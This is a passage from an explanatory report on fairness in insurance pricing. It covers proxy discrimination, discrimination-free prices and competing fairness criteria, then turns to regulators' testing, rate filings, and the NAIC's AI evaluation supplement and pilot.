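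Later British figures fit either explanation. Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* reports that in the first three months of 2025, 30-year-olds with the title "Mr" got an average lowest quote of more than £1,100, the highest of any title at that age. Two comparison websites said that insurers do not use titles directly. Men may have more powerful cars, higher mileage or more convictions, all of which insurers can lawfully use to set prices. The averages do not control for these factors, so they cannot show whether insurers gave such factors more weight because the factors stand in for sex. HM Treasury reached a similar conclusion about final prices, because insurers had found new ways to measure risk since the ban.

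A ban on pricing by sex can also change who buys private health insurance, because customers may have a public alternative, which drivers do not. German private insurers charged women more before December 2012, while the public system never priced by sex. *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection* (2018) found that after the ban, women became more likely, relative to men, to move from public to private insurance. Women have higher health costs on average, so private insurers got a more expensive mix of customers.

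## Testing a risk model for discrimination through proxies

When researchers dropped sex from a regression on German motor premiums, engine power became a proxy for it. This is *proxy discrimination*, in which a permitted factor affects the price because it stands in for a protected characteristic. It can arise without intent whenever an insurer fits a model to claims. Whether it breaks the law depends on the jurisdiction.

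### Why deleting the characteristic leaves its influence

Suppose an insurer has two groups of customers, A and B, of equal size. Members of group A cost 300 a year to insure and members of group B cost 500, wherever they live. The customers are spread evenly over two postcodes, but group A makes up 80 per cent of postcode 1 and only 20 per cent of postcode 2. The law forbids pricing by group, so the insurer deletes that column from its data and fits the model on postcode alone. The model predicts the average cost in each postcode:

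Postcode 1: 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 500 = 340

Postcode 2: 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 500 = 460

A member of group A now pays 120 more in postcode 2 than in postcode 1, even though that person's expected claims would be the same in both. The difference comes entirely from the mix of groups living in each postcode.

The same thing happens with any number of factors. Let *D* be the protected characteristic, *X* everything else the insurer knows about the customer, and *Y* the claims cost. Then:

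E[*Y* | *X*] = Σ E[*Y* | *X*, *d*] × P(*d* | *X*), summed over the groups *d*

The last term is the probability that a customer with factors *X* belongs to group *d*. The insurer never calculates this probability, but a model fitted without *D* estimates the left-hand side of the equation, so the probability is built into its predictions.

*Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) explains that proxy discrimination occurs only when both the protected characteristic affects expected cost and the other factors carry information about that characteristic. If both groups cost 400, or if each postcode were half A and half B, the model would predict 400 everywhere. Machine learning makes this information easier to exploit because its models are good at finding associations. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026) warn in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*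 that these can include spurious or undesired associations.

*What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it gives the same prices in any two portfolios that differ only in how *X* and *D* are associated. The two portfolios must have the same expected claims for every kind of customer, the same mix of *X* and the same mix of *D*. The model above fails this test. At a rival insurer whose group A customers mostly live in postcode 2, the same method would charge 460 in postcode 1 and 340 in postcode 2.

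Deleting every factor that correlates with the protected characteristic would also remove real predictors of claims. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) compares two factors in places where both correlate with race. A customer's native language may have little direct effect on claims and serve mainly as a proxy. Diabetes is also more common in some ethnic groups, but it directly raises health costs. The aim is to keep the direct effect of diabetes in the price and remove only the effect that comes from its link to race.

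There is some evidence that discrimination through proxies occurs in practice. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes an analysis of a motor insurance portfolio. In that analysis, standard models would charge young members of one ethnic minority more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices.

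### The discrimination-free price

Lindholm and his co-authors' correction replaces P(*d* | *X*) with weights that are the same for every customer:

price(*X*) = Σ E[*Y* | *X*, *d*] × *w*(*d*), summed over the groups *d*

An insurer would calculate it like this:

1. Fit the risk model on all the data, including the protected characteristic.
2. Predict each customer's cost as if they belonged to each group in turn.
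3. Average those predictions, using the same weights for everyone.

With equal weights, the price in both postcodes is 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 500 = 400. The insurer needs *D* to fit the model, but not to quote a price. The calculation is essentially Pope and Sydnor's. Lindholm and colleagues added a probabilistic justification and a way to correct the total premium.

Their own illustration uses made-up health insurance data, in which 85 per cent of smokers but only 30 per cent of non-smokers are women. Weighting by the sexes' shares of the portfolio gives these claim frequencies:

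| | Women | Men | Sex deleted | Discrimination-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

Deleting sex from the model gives smokers a relativity of 1.30. The correction lowers this to 1.09, because most of the apparent effect of smoking came from smokers in these data being mostly women.

The insurer has to choose the weights. The natural choice is each group's share of the insurer's portfolio, but this may differ from the group's share of the population. If group A made up 60 per cent of the insurer's customers and half of the population, portfolio weights would give a price of 380 and population weights 400. Hansen and colleagues point out that a regulator may care about the people to whom the insurer will offer its prices, and the mix of groups among them can differ from that among current customers.

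The insurer must also check its total premium. In the smoking example, the corrected frequencies add up to 110.8 claims, but the data contain 112. The total is too low because the gap between women and men is wider among smokers, where women are concentrated. The insurer could multiply every prediction by 1.011 or raise the weight on women from 44.8 to 48.3 per cent.

The hardest requirement is data on *D*. Insurers often know a customer's sex, but rarely their ethnicity. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents a neural network that can learn from incomplete records. The network takes only the permitted factors as inputs and predicts both a cost for each group and the customer's group. It uses the predicted group where the actual one is missing. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an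 ordinary network when all records were complete, and much more accurate than a network fitted only to the complete records when many were incomplete. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) extends the method to data in which privacy protection obscures each person's group.

The correction also assumes the underlying cost model is right. If a group has few records, the model may estimate its costs badly, and averaging over groups won't fix the error.

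Another difficulty is that an insurer would face adverse selection if it were the only one to adopt the method. Customers in postcode 1 cost 340 on average, so a rival that simply deletes *D* can undercut the corrected price of 400 and win them. The insurer with the corrected price would be left with customers from postcode 2, who cost 460 on average.

### Fairness criteria and where they conflict

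Researchers have proposed many criteria for a fair price. These four matter most in insurance:

- *Unawareness* means that the pricing formula does not use the protected characteristic.
- *Demographic parity* means that prices are statistically independent of it. A weaker version requires only equal average prices.
- *Conditional demographic parity* means equal average prices for two groups once accepted risk factors are held fixed.
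- *Calibration within groups* means that, among customers with the same predicted cost, each group's actual average cost equals that prediction.

To see the conflicts, suppose postcode does affect claims, and everyone in postcode 2 costs 100 more than before. In the table, postcode counts as an accepted risk factor.

| Pricing method | Postcode 1 | Postcode 2 | Group A average | Group B average | Criteria met |
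|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use group | A 300, B 500 | A 400, B 600 | 320 | 580 | Calibration within groups |
| Delete group | 340 | 560 | 384 | 516 | Unawareness, conditional demographic parity |
| Discrimination-free | 400 | 500 | 420 | 480 | Unawareness, conditional demographic parity |
| Same price for all | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 | Unawareness, both kinds of parity |

Only the method that uses group membership is calibrated within groups. The others charge groups A and B the same in each postcode, although B costs 200 more to insure, so they overcharge A and undercharge B.

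The discrimination-free price does not equalise the group averages. Group B still pays 60 more, because more of its members live in the postcode with higher claims. Removing proxy discrimination can even widen the gap. If postcode 2 instead cost 100 less than postcode 1, deleting group would give averages of 344 for A and 356 for B, while the discrimination-free price would give 380 and 320. The proxy effect had more than offset the postcode difference in B's favour. Lindholm and colleagues prove that, in general, neither demographic parity nor the absence of proxy discrimination guarantees the other.

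Conditional demographic parity depends heavily on which factors the regulator accepts. Deleting group produces prices that pass if postcode is accepted. If the regulator rejected postcode, nothing would be held fixed and the criterion would become plain demographic parity, which the same prices fail by 132. When every factor other than *D* is accepted, a price that leaves out *D* always passes, as Boonen and colleagues note, so the test can't detect proxy discrimination.

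*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* gives an example of a price that seems unobjectionable but fails several criteria. Expected claims depend only on a factor *X*₁, and the insurer charges the expected cost. The protected characteristic has no effect on claims once the other factors are known, but its correlation of 0.1 with *X*₁ is enough to violate demographic parity. If demographic parity were required, this insurer could not use *X*₁, but a rival could if its customers showed no such correlation.

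The price also fails *predictive parity*, which requires that the protected characteristic add no information about claims once the prediction is known. It fails because a factor *X*₂, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected characteristic, affects how much claims vary but not their average, and predictive parity concerns the whole distribution of claims. The price does satisfy the weaker condition in the list above, which concerns only averages.

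### The case for each criterion in insurance

Unawareness is the easiest rule to follow and to enforce. Many EU insurers respond to the ban on pricing by sex by not collecting data on sex, according to Boonen and colleagues. Supporters can also point to the European Commission's guidance on true risk factors. But an insurer without data on sex can't check whether its model uses a proxy for sex.

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) uses demographic parity partly because it is easy to explain to the people affected. The method adds a penalty to the model's prediction error for any dependence between predictions and protected characteristics, and the analyst sets the penalty's weight. Ireland's private health insurance comes close to demographic parity in practice, since everyone in a plan pays the same price regardless of health.

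Parity has to hold for combinations of characteristics too. Suppose there are four equally large groups, and minority women and majority men each pay 500, while minority men and majority women each pay 400. Women, men, the minority and the majority all pay 450 on average, but minority women pay 100 more than majority women. Researchers call this *fairness gerrymandering*, and Lee and his co-authors designed their penalty to catch it.

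The objection to demographic parity is that it ignores real differences in risk and can hurt some of the people it is meant to help. Under the flat price in the table, a member of group B in postcode 1 pays 450 instead of the discrimination-free price of 400. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a thesis that covers insurance among other fields, identifies cases where fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

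Conditional demographic parity is a compromise, because it allows price differences that accepted risk factors explain. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) favour it for measuring an overall price gap, and favour a separate test when an auditor suspects that a particular factor is acting as a proxy. Both tests match American regulators' proposals, and neither requires the auditor to see inside the model.

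Calibration within groups appeals most to actuaries because it keeps prices tied to cost. Calibrating within each sex would require setting prices by sex, which EU law forbids. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* therefore suggests calibrating within levels of a permitted factor that is strongly correlated with sex. An insurer could do this to show that it follows the spirit of the law as well as the letter. But if the factor's link with claims comes partly from sex, calibration also preserves the part of the price difference that comes from sex.

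Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, propose an adjustable limit on price differences instead. Among customers with the same *X*, the lowest price divided by the highest must be at least *α*, and their premiums together must cover their expected claims. In the first example, groups A and B cost 300 and 500 in postcode 1, a ratio of 0.6. With *α* at 0.8, the prices would be about 328 and 410. Prices would still depend on group, so the method would suit only jurisdictions that limit the use of a characteristic without banning it.

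At *α* = 1, everyone in postcode 1 pays 340 and everyone in postcode 2 pays 460. Zhang and his co-authors call this the "solidarity fair" premium, because customers with the same permitted factors share their risks. Lindholm's group regards the same premium as proxy discrimination. The two groups disagree about whether customers should share risks only with those who have the same permitted factors or with the whole portfolio.

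### What the adjustments cost in accuracy

Boonen and colleagues compared several methods on two motor insurance datasets, with sex as the protected characteristic. The larger dataset contains 100,000 third-party liability policies, for which they predicted the cost of property damage. The table shows their results with XGBoost. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual claims.

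| Method | Error | Increase in error | Women's average prediction ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use sex | 459.10 | – | 0.743 |
| Delete sex | 462.37 | 0.7% | 0.892 |
| Discrimination-free | 461.30 | 0.5% | 0.885 |
| Match predictions by rank | 461.32 | 0.5% | 0.889 |
| Remove differences between the sexes from the inputs | 465.78 | 1.5% | 0.946 |
| Combined model | 462.71 | 0.8% | 0.936 |

As in the comparisons of risk models, small percentages can matter here, because most of the error is chance.

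Some of the differences between methods are probably noise or come from how the researchers implemented them. In theory, no price that ignores sex can have a lower squared error than the price from a model fitted without it, but the discrimination-free price had a lower one here. The rank method replaces part of a woman's prediction with that of the man at the same rank among men, and vice versa. This should make the two averages equal, but women's average prediction was still 11 per cent lower.

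Removing differences between the sexes from the inputs brought the averages closest together, but it can produce odd results for individuals. The method would replace each driver's engine power, for example, with its difference from the average for their sex. The German averages are 78 kilowatts for young men and 59 for young women, so a young man with a 78-kilowatt car would get a value of 0 and a young woman with the same car would get 19. She may therefore pay more to insure it. Lindholm and colleagues object that such adjustments use the protected characteristic explicitly and so bring back direct discrimination.

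Boonen and his co-authors also checked whether similar customers got similar predictions. XGBoost did badly on this measure after they deleted sex. They attribute this to the model reconstructing sex from complicated combinations of other factors. A small change in one factor could then change the prediction a lot. Their combined model did best, and came close to the input adjustment on group averages. But its selection depended on the weights they chose: 30 per cent each for accuracy, group averages and similar treatment, and 10 per cent for a measure of whether changing someone's sex would change the prediction.

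In the smaller dataset, which has 17,001 French policies from 2003 and 2004, most of the methods shifted costs from older to younger customers within each sex but shifted little between women and men. Only the input adjustment made young women clearly subsidise young men. The effect of a method therefore depends on the portfolio, so an insurer would have to test it on its own customers.

### Tests in Colorado and New York

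Colorado's 2021 law on outside data and algorithms left the details of testing to the state's insurance regulator, which published a draft test for life insurance underwriting in 2023. As Huang and Hooker describe it, the insurer would first estimate each customer's race or ethnicity if it did not know it, and then check its results:

1. Regress the approval decision or the premium rate on race and ethnicity, with the option of adding a limited set of approved control variables.
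2. If no racial or ethnic difference is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, the model passes.
3. If one is, check its size. The model still passes if the difference is below 5 percentage points for approvals, or below 5 per cent of the average premium for prices.

In a further test, the insurer looks for the variables responsible by running one regression with race and one without, and comparing the coefficients on its non-traditional variables, such as those from outside data. If a variable's coefficient changes, that is evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination.

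In the first postcode example, the result of the price test depends on which controls the regulator approves. The average premium is 400, so the limit is 20. After the insurer removes the group variable, group A pays 364 on average and group B pays 436. The gap of 72 exceeds the limit, so the prices fail. If the regulator approved postcode as a control, the gap would be zero and the same prices would pass.

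The test for individual variables should detect the proxy, but only if it uses claims data. In a regression of claims on postcode, living in postcode 2 adds 120. Adding group to the regression reduces this to zero, which shows that postcode is a proxy. In a regression of prices, the coefficient is 120 with or without group, because postcode completely determines the price. Prices alone can't reveal the proxy when the regression includes every rating factor in the right form. The US Federal Trade Commission used claims costs when it applied the same idea to credit-based insurance scores in 2007.

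Huang and Hooker also criticise the use of statistical significance, because a test on a small sample can miss a real problem. Suppose the true gap is 25, above the limit of 20, and prices within each group have a standard deviation of 100. With 100 customers from each group, a measured gap of 25 would not be significant and the model would pass. They recommend an *equivalence test*, which requires the insurer to show that the gap is small. In this example, the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 48. The insurer would not pass, because the interval extends above 20, but since it also includes values below 20, the result would be "insufficient information" and the insurer would have to collect more data.

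In their 2026 paper, Huang and Hooker still describe Colorado's numerical test as a draft. A separate Colorado regulation on how insurers govern their use of outside data and algorithms took effect for life insurers in November 2023. The state extended it to private motor and health insurance in October 2025.

New York's Department of Financial Services proposed its own guidance in January 2024 and adopted a final version that July. The proposal asked insurers to show that their data do not serve as proxies for protected classes in ways that lead to unfair or unlawful discrimination, and to identify the variables that drive differences between groups. Its suggested measures include:

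- the *adverse impact ratio*, which divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's
- the *denials odds ratio*, which compares the odds that the insurer rejects applicants from each group
- the *standardised mean difference*, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation
- z-tests and t-tests of whether a difference is larger than chance would explain.

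According to Huang and Hooker, the proposal did not settle whether insurers should calculate these before or after allowing for differences in risk. That choice can decide the result, as it does in the postcode example.

The result also depends on the threshold. A common benchmark from American employment law is a ratio of at least 0.8. Group A's average price of 364 divided by group B's 436 is 0.83, which would pass, but the same gap is more than three times Colorado's proposed limit.

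### How price-setting can undo a fair risk model

All these adjustments apply to the pure premium, but customers pay the quoted price. Suppose an insurer uses the discrimination-free cost of 400 in both postcodes and then sets the most profitable price in each. If customers in postcode 1 have a price elasticity of 5 and those in postcode 2 an elasticity of 3, the earlier formula gives prices of 500 and 600. Group A then pays 520 on average and group B pays 580. The demand model causes this difference, even though the risk model treats the postcodes identically.

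Customers' choices can have a similar effect without any price optimisation. Suppose the insurer charges 400 to everyone, and half the customers in postcode 1 leave for a rival that charges 340. The remaining customers cost 420 on average, so the insurer has to raise its price to 420 to break even. Across the two companies, group A now pays 388 on average and group B pays 412, because more of group A live in postcode 1, where the rival's cheaper offer is available.

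Huang and Hooker say that demand and price optimisation can undo the fairness of a cost model, and cite as evidence two 2025 working papers that Huang co-wrote. The size of the effect in real markets is less clear, and will depend on how strongly price sensitivity is linked to the protected characteristic and how freely the insurer may vary its loading. Comparisons of fairness methods often leave out demand and price optimisation. Boonen and his co-authors, for example, deliberately set aside competition and customer loyalty.

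Both insurers in these examples would pass a test of the risk model alone. A test of final prices could detect the gap between 520 and 580, unless postcode were among the approved controls. It would not detect the gap between 388 and 412 if each company were tested separately, because each charges all its own customers the same price.

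## Examining an insurer's pricing from filings, data requests and inspections

A regulator that wants to test an insurer's final prices as well as its risk model has to get both from the insurer. In most US states, insurers routinely file their rates with the regulator, and much of this material becomes public. European and British supervisors usually see an insurer's full set of rates, called a tariff, only when they ask for it.

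### What American insurers file

A *rate filing* is the document in which an insurer gives a state regulator its rates, rules and supporting data. States differ in when the insurer may start charging the new rates:

- Under *prior approval*, the insurer must wait until the regulator approves them. California works this way.
- Under *file-and-use*, the insurer can charge them once it has filed, and the regulator can object later. Texas works this way.
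- Under *use-and-file*, the insurer can start first and file soon afterwards, as in Wisconsin.

Prior approval gives the regulator more leverage, because an insurer waiting for a rate increase has a reason to answer questions. Under the other systems, customers may pay the new prices for months before anyone examines the model behind them. But many prior-approval states treat a filing as approved if the regulator doesn't act within a set period, so approval doesn't prove that anyone checked the model.

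Most filings go through SERFF, an electronic system that belongs to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state regulators coordinate their work. Many states let the public read filings online. The most useful part is the rate manual, which contains the base rates, the relativities and the order in which to apply them. Suppose the base rate is 400, and a driver's relativities are 1.3 for territory, 1.8 for age, 1.1 for the car and 0.85 for a credit-based insurance score, with a flat fee of 30 on top:

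400 × 1.3 × 1.8 × 1.1 × 0.85 + 30 = 905.16

Anyone with the manual can repeat this calculation for any driver. The result is the quoted price, so the manual includes the loading as well as the pure premium.

Filings often also compare the relativity now in use, the one that the insurer's claims data indicate, and the one it has selected. For example:

| | Current | Indicated by claims | Selected |
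|---|---|---|---|
| Territory 1 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| Territory 2 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

Here the insurer raises prices in territory 1 almost to the level that claims justify, but barely cuts them in territory 2, where customers are overpaying. The common practice of phasing in changes to avoid sudden jumps in price would not explain why the increase is large and the cut is tiny. A regulator who saw this pattern mainly among customers who rarely switch insurers would have good reason to ask about price optimisation.

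### Linear models and tree ensembles in a filing

A 2020 NAIC white paper on predictive models lists what regulators should ask for when they review a GLM, and the NAIC later added guidance on tree-based models. The two kinds of filing look quite different:

| | GLM | Tree ensemble, such as gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | One coefficient per category, which the reader can turn into a relativity | Thousands of conditions and leaf values |
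| Uncertainty | A standard error for each coefficient | No direct equivalent, so the insurer shows results on policies held back from the fitting |
| Effect of one factor | Visible in the table | Rankings of factors by importance, and plots of the average prediction as one factor changes |
| Working out a price by hand | A few multiplications | Impractical |

A boosted model with 1,000 trees of eight leaves each has 7,000 conditions and 8,000 leaf values. An insurer can print them all, but a reviewer would have to load them into a computer to learn anything. Plots of the model's average predictions are easier to read but can hide interactions. Suppose the model adds an extra 20 per cent for young drivers of powerful cars, and a tenth of the insurer's customers have powerful cars. A plot of the average prediction by age would show young drivers only about 2 per cent higher than they would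 be without the interaction.

Some insurers sort customers into bands with a complex model and file a relativity for each band. This keeps the manual short, but a reader can't tell which band a customer belongs in without the model.

### What insurers withhold as trade secrets

State law generally lets insurers ask the regulator to keep part of a filing confidential as a trade secret. The argument for secrecy is that a rival could otherwise copy a model that cost a great deal to develop. Vendors of credit-based insurance scores and catastrophe models rely heavily on this argument because they sell the same formula to many insurers. Even when the regulator can read the formula, the public sees only the table of relativities that the insurer applies to the score.

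One secret component can make the rest of the manual much less useful. If relativities for the insurance score run from 0.7 to 1.9, the driver in the example could pay anywhere from about 751 to 1,986. An outsider can still measure the effect of every other factor by assuming a score, but can't say what a particular person would pay.

States differ on which information from insurers is public. In California, the public can inspect any information that insurers give the insurance commissioner under Proposition 103. In 2004, the state's Supreme Court applied that provision to figures on where State Farm sold its policies, although the company argued that they were trade secrets.

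### How researchers rebuild premiums from filings

Economists have used rate manuals to calculate home insurance prices without requesting quotes. In a 2024 working paper, Judson Boomhower and his co-authors combined premiums derived from insurers' California filings with data on the wildfire risk of individual properties. Insurers with cruder measures of this risk charged relatively high prices in high-risk areas or didn't sell there. The pattern fits a "winner's curse", in which an insurer with poor information tends to win the customers whose risk it has underestimated.

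A filing can occasionally reveal the loading too. In 2020, the news site The Markup and Consumer Reports analysed a plan that Allstate had filed in Maryland in 2013. For each of more than 90,000 customers, the filing showed the current price, the price that Allstate's new risk model supported and the price Allstate proposed to charge. Some customers who already paid a lot would have faced increases of up to 20 per cent, while increases for others stopped at about 5 per cent. Customers who had been far overpaying would have got discounts of less than 1 per cent. Maryland rejected the plan, so nobody there paid these prices. Filings with this much detail about individuals are rare.

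Premiums rebuilt from a manual have other limits. The manual contains the price for every possible customer but not how many customers of each kind the insurer has. It may also omit some rules for refusing applicants. Large groups own several insurers with different rates, and a driver's price depends on which one the group assigns them to.

### European and British access

Unlike most US states, EU member states generally cannot require insurers to get prior approval for their premium scales or to report them systematically, because the Solvency II directive, the EU's main law on insurers' finances, forbids it. National supervisors can still ask a particular insurer for its tariff and the calculations behind it, as Italy's supervisor did when it examined a sample of companies' use of nationality in pricing. The answers don't normally become public, so European researchers have no archive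 of rate manuals to work from.

In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor, published an opinion to national supervisors on AI governance and risk management. It covers AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, including those that price motor and home insurance. EIOPA expects insurers to assess each system's risk and apply proportionate controls on fairness, data quality, record-keeping, explanations, human oversight and security. The opinion interprets existing insurance law, so it does not require insurers to file tariffs, and it lets national supervisors decide how closely to examine these systems.

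British insurers don't file tariffs for approval either. The Financial Conduct Authority can demand information from a firm, or have an outside expert review it at the firm's expense. The conduct rules that give it grounds to ask for information include the renewal-price and fair-value rules and the Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required firms to monitor the results that different groups of customers get.

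The British regulator used data requests to obtain records of what individual customers paid, which it then used to evaluate the renewal-price rule. American filings usually lack such records, but an American rate manual gives the pricing formula, which the British records don't include. A regulator needs both the formula and the customer records to check whether an insurer follows its own rules.

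### From the 2023 bulletin to a set of exam questions

American regulators can also examine insurers after prices take effect, and they have been working out how to use this power on AI. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI systems. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for governing AI. It also lists the documents that a regulator may request. A model bulletin has no force until a state issues it. Hilton (2026) reported in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* that, according to an NAIC representative, about half the states had adopted it in full or in part.

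The bulletin left examiners without a common set of questions, so an NAIC working group drafted the AI Systems Evaluation Tool in 2025. By August 2026 the group had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The new name fits its purpose better, because it supplements existing examination handbooks and does not itself evaluate any system. The NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a set of meeting papers, contains version 5.0, which has four exhibits:

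- Exhibit A asks how many AI systems and models the insurer uses in each part of its business, such as marketing, quotes and ratemaking. It also requests an inventory with each model's purpose, risk level and effect on consumers.
- Exhibit B covers the insurer's programme for governing AI. The insurer either writes a narrative or completes a checklist, with the document and page number that support each answer.
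- Exhibit C covers high-risk models individually, including the version, the developer, known limitations, the date of the last test and any regulatory action over the model.
- Exhibit D lists 25 types of data, from aerial images to voice analysis, and asks how the models use each one and who supplies it.

A regulator can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI. If the review continues, the insurer uses its own criteria to decide which models count as high-risk for Exhibit C. An insurer that rated its demand model as moderate-risk could therefore leave it out unless the regulator asked for it by name.

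None of the four exhibits includes a request for a model's coefficients, its code or the prices it produces. States can add their own questions, but a regulator with complete answers to the standard questions would still not know what any customer should pay. The supplement has also moved away from rate review. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluations*, an earlier draft, listed product review among its uses, but version 5.0 lists only examinations and financial analysis.

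### The 12-state pilot

Twelve states tested the tool from March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The NAIC (2026) planned for them to meet monthly until September, but they met nearly every week. Some added the tool's questions to examinations they had already planned, and others sent a separate questionnaire. According to NAIC papers (2026) for the July meeting, some states had not yet sent anything because they were waiting for a suitable examination.

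This flexibility makes the pilot a better test of the wording than of insurers' conduct. States asked different companies different questions in different settings, so nobody can use the answers to compare insurers. The published lessons are mostly about definitions, such as what counts as "material" and how an AI model differs from an AI system.

Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised insurers to treat a request as effectively an early examination, because their answers could influence what regulators examined next. Insurers therefore have reason to answer carefully but disclose no more than they must.

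### Whether generalised linear models count as AI

For pricing, the most important question is whether the tool should cover GLMs, which nearly all personal insurers use. At a February 2026 meeting, a participant asked why the draft no longer defined GLMs (NAIC minutes, 2026). In July, a panel of actuarial organisations spoke to the working group about GLMs.

The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, asked the regulators to exclude GLMs and GAMs. It argued that these models have transparent structures, that insurers already have procedures for governing them, and that including them would add a lot of reporting for little benefit. It also cited a letter in which EIOPA considered leaving the models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. EIOPA concluded, in the council's words, that their risks come "primarily from governance and business practices" and not from the type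 of model.

That conclusion can also support including GLMs, because the supplement is largely a set of questions about governance and business practices. If the risk lies in these, regulators have as much reason to ask about a GLM as about a neural network. A GLM can also use a proxy for a protected characteristic, and a reader can't detect this from its coefficients without claims data. The council's point about duplicate work is stronger in states where regulators have already reviewed the same GLM in a rate filing.

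Version 5.0 still includes GLMs but counts them separately from generative AI and other machine learning. It describes them as one machine-learning technique among many, "not without risk of causing unfair discrimination". A regulator who sees from Exhibit A that an insurer uses only GLMs can decide not to ask further questions.

### Other objections and what the regulators changed

The industry had criticised the project from the start. Before the pilot, the life insurers' association asked for a more thoroughly developed tool and more time to comment, in letters that the NAIC published. Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, answered that regulators don't have to use the tool and that it is part of the ordinary process of examining companies, as Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*. The regulators went ahead with the pilot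 but accepted several later requests:

| Life insurers' request, July 2026 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Narrow the definition of an AI system to exclude fixed formulas | Definition still broad, with a separate one for AI models |
| Let companies give several states the same answers | Regulators may accept earlier answers that are still current |
| Clarify confidentiality | States keep answers confidential as their own law allows, and should cite that law |
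| Drop legal work and services for agents from Exhibit A | Dropped |
| Drop Exhibit D, or limit it to high-risk models | Kept, with one column fewer |

Exhibit D is worth keeping for pricing reviews, although the association called it burdensome and of limited regulatory value. It shows regulators which purchased data an insurer feeds into its models, information that customers and outside auditors rarely get.

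Most of a rate filing is public, but the confidentiality rule keeps an insurer's answers to the supplement with the regulator. Researchers therefore can't check whether the regulator's conclusions follow from those answers.

### Where the supplement stands

The working group planned to publish version 5.0 in September for 30 days of comment and version 6.0 in October for 14 days, then consider version 7.0 for adoption in November. The NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026), which sets out the group's tasks and meetings, lists a public call on 2 November and a session in Texas on 16 November. The NAIC's September agenda, *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026), scheduled the group's parent committee to meet a day later.

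These documents show that a vote was planned but not its result, so the minutes are needed to confirm whether the supplement was adopted. Even if adopted, the supplement would give states an optional set of questions and impose no new duty on insurers.

Some of the pilot states are also acting on their own. California announced a survey of insurers' use of AI, with answers due on 30 December, and a public workshop on 15 December, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Connecticut has proposed requiring insurers to keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims, and to have a way to stop unauthorised actions by AI, according to Rodriguez's *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (4 December 2026). A duty to keep testing would go further than the supplement, in which insurers mainly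 describe the tests they already do.

### Data and models from outside vendors

An insurer can't fully answer questions about a score or model it buys, as the British regulator found when it asked firms about purchased data. The NAIC's Third-Party Data and Models Working Group has proposed a framework under which vendors would register with state regulators, who could then question them directly.

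The group published the framework for comment on 9 December 2025. The life insurers' association responded in February 2026 with a letter, Gyger and Bayerle's *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026). Silverstein's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026) reports that the group was still discussing revisions on 23 March. The November agenda included another session.

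With direct access to vendors, one review of a roof-condition score used by 30 insurers could replace 30 sets of second-hand answers. Direct access would also expose a weakness that no single insurer can see. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers, told the AI working group in August 2026 that one fault at a shared supplier could affect many companies at once. A vendor's update can also change an insurer's results when the insurer has changed nothing, and insurers may struggle to negotiate contracts that give them testing rights or notice of updates.

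But a vendor knows only its own part of the calculation. It can explain why a roof scored 40 out of 100, while the insurer decides whether that score adds 5 per cent to the price or leads to a refusal. The regulator would still have to examine how each insurer uses the score.

### A procedure for reviewing a pricing model

A supervisor with access to an insurer's records can follow a price from the application form to the customer's bill. The first step is an inventory of every model that can affect the price, whether or not the insurer calls it AI. The supplement places price optimisation under ratemaking, demand modelling under marketing and retention modelling under underwriting, so a request limited to ratemaking might miss the model that sets the loading. Staff may also forget to list a model, so the supervisor should trace a few real quotes through the insurer's computer system and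 check that every model they pass through is in the inventory.

For each model, the reviewer then needs a data dictionary, the sources of the data, and the rule for missing values. If that rule gives people without a credit history the same relativity as people with a poor one, recent immigrants may pay more although the insurer knows nothing bad about them. A list of inputs, such as the one in Exhibit D, doesn't show how much each input changes the price or whether the data about a particular customer are right. To find errors, the reviewer can compare a sample of records with the originals, such as court records of driving convictions.

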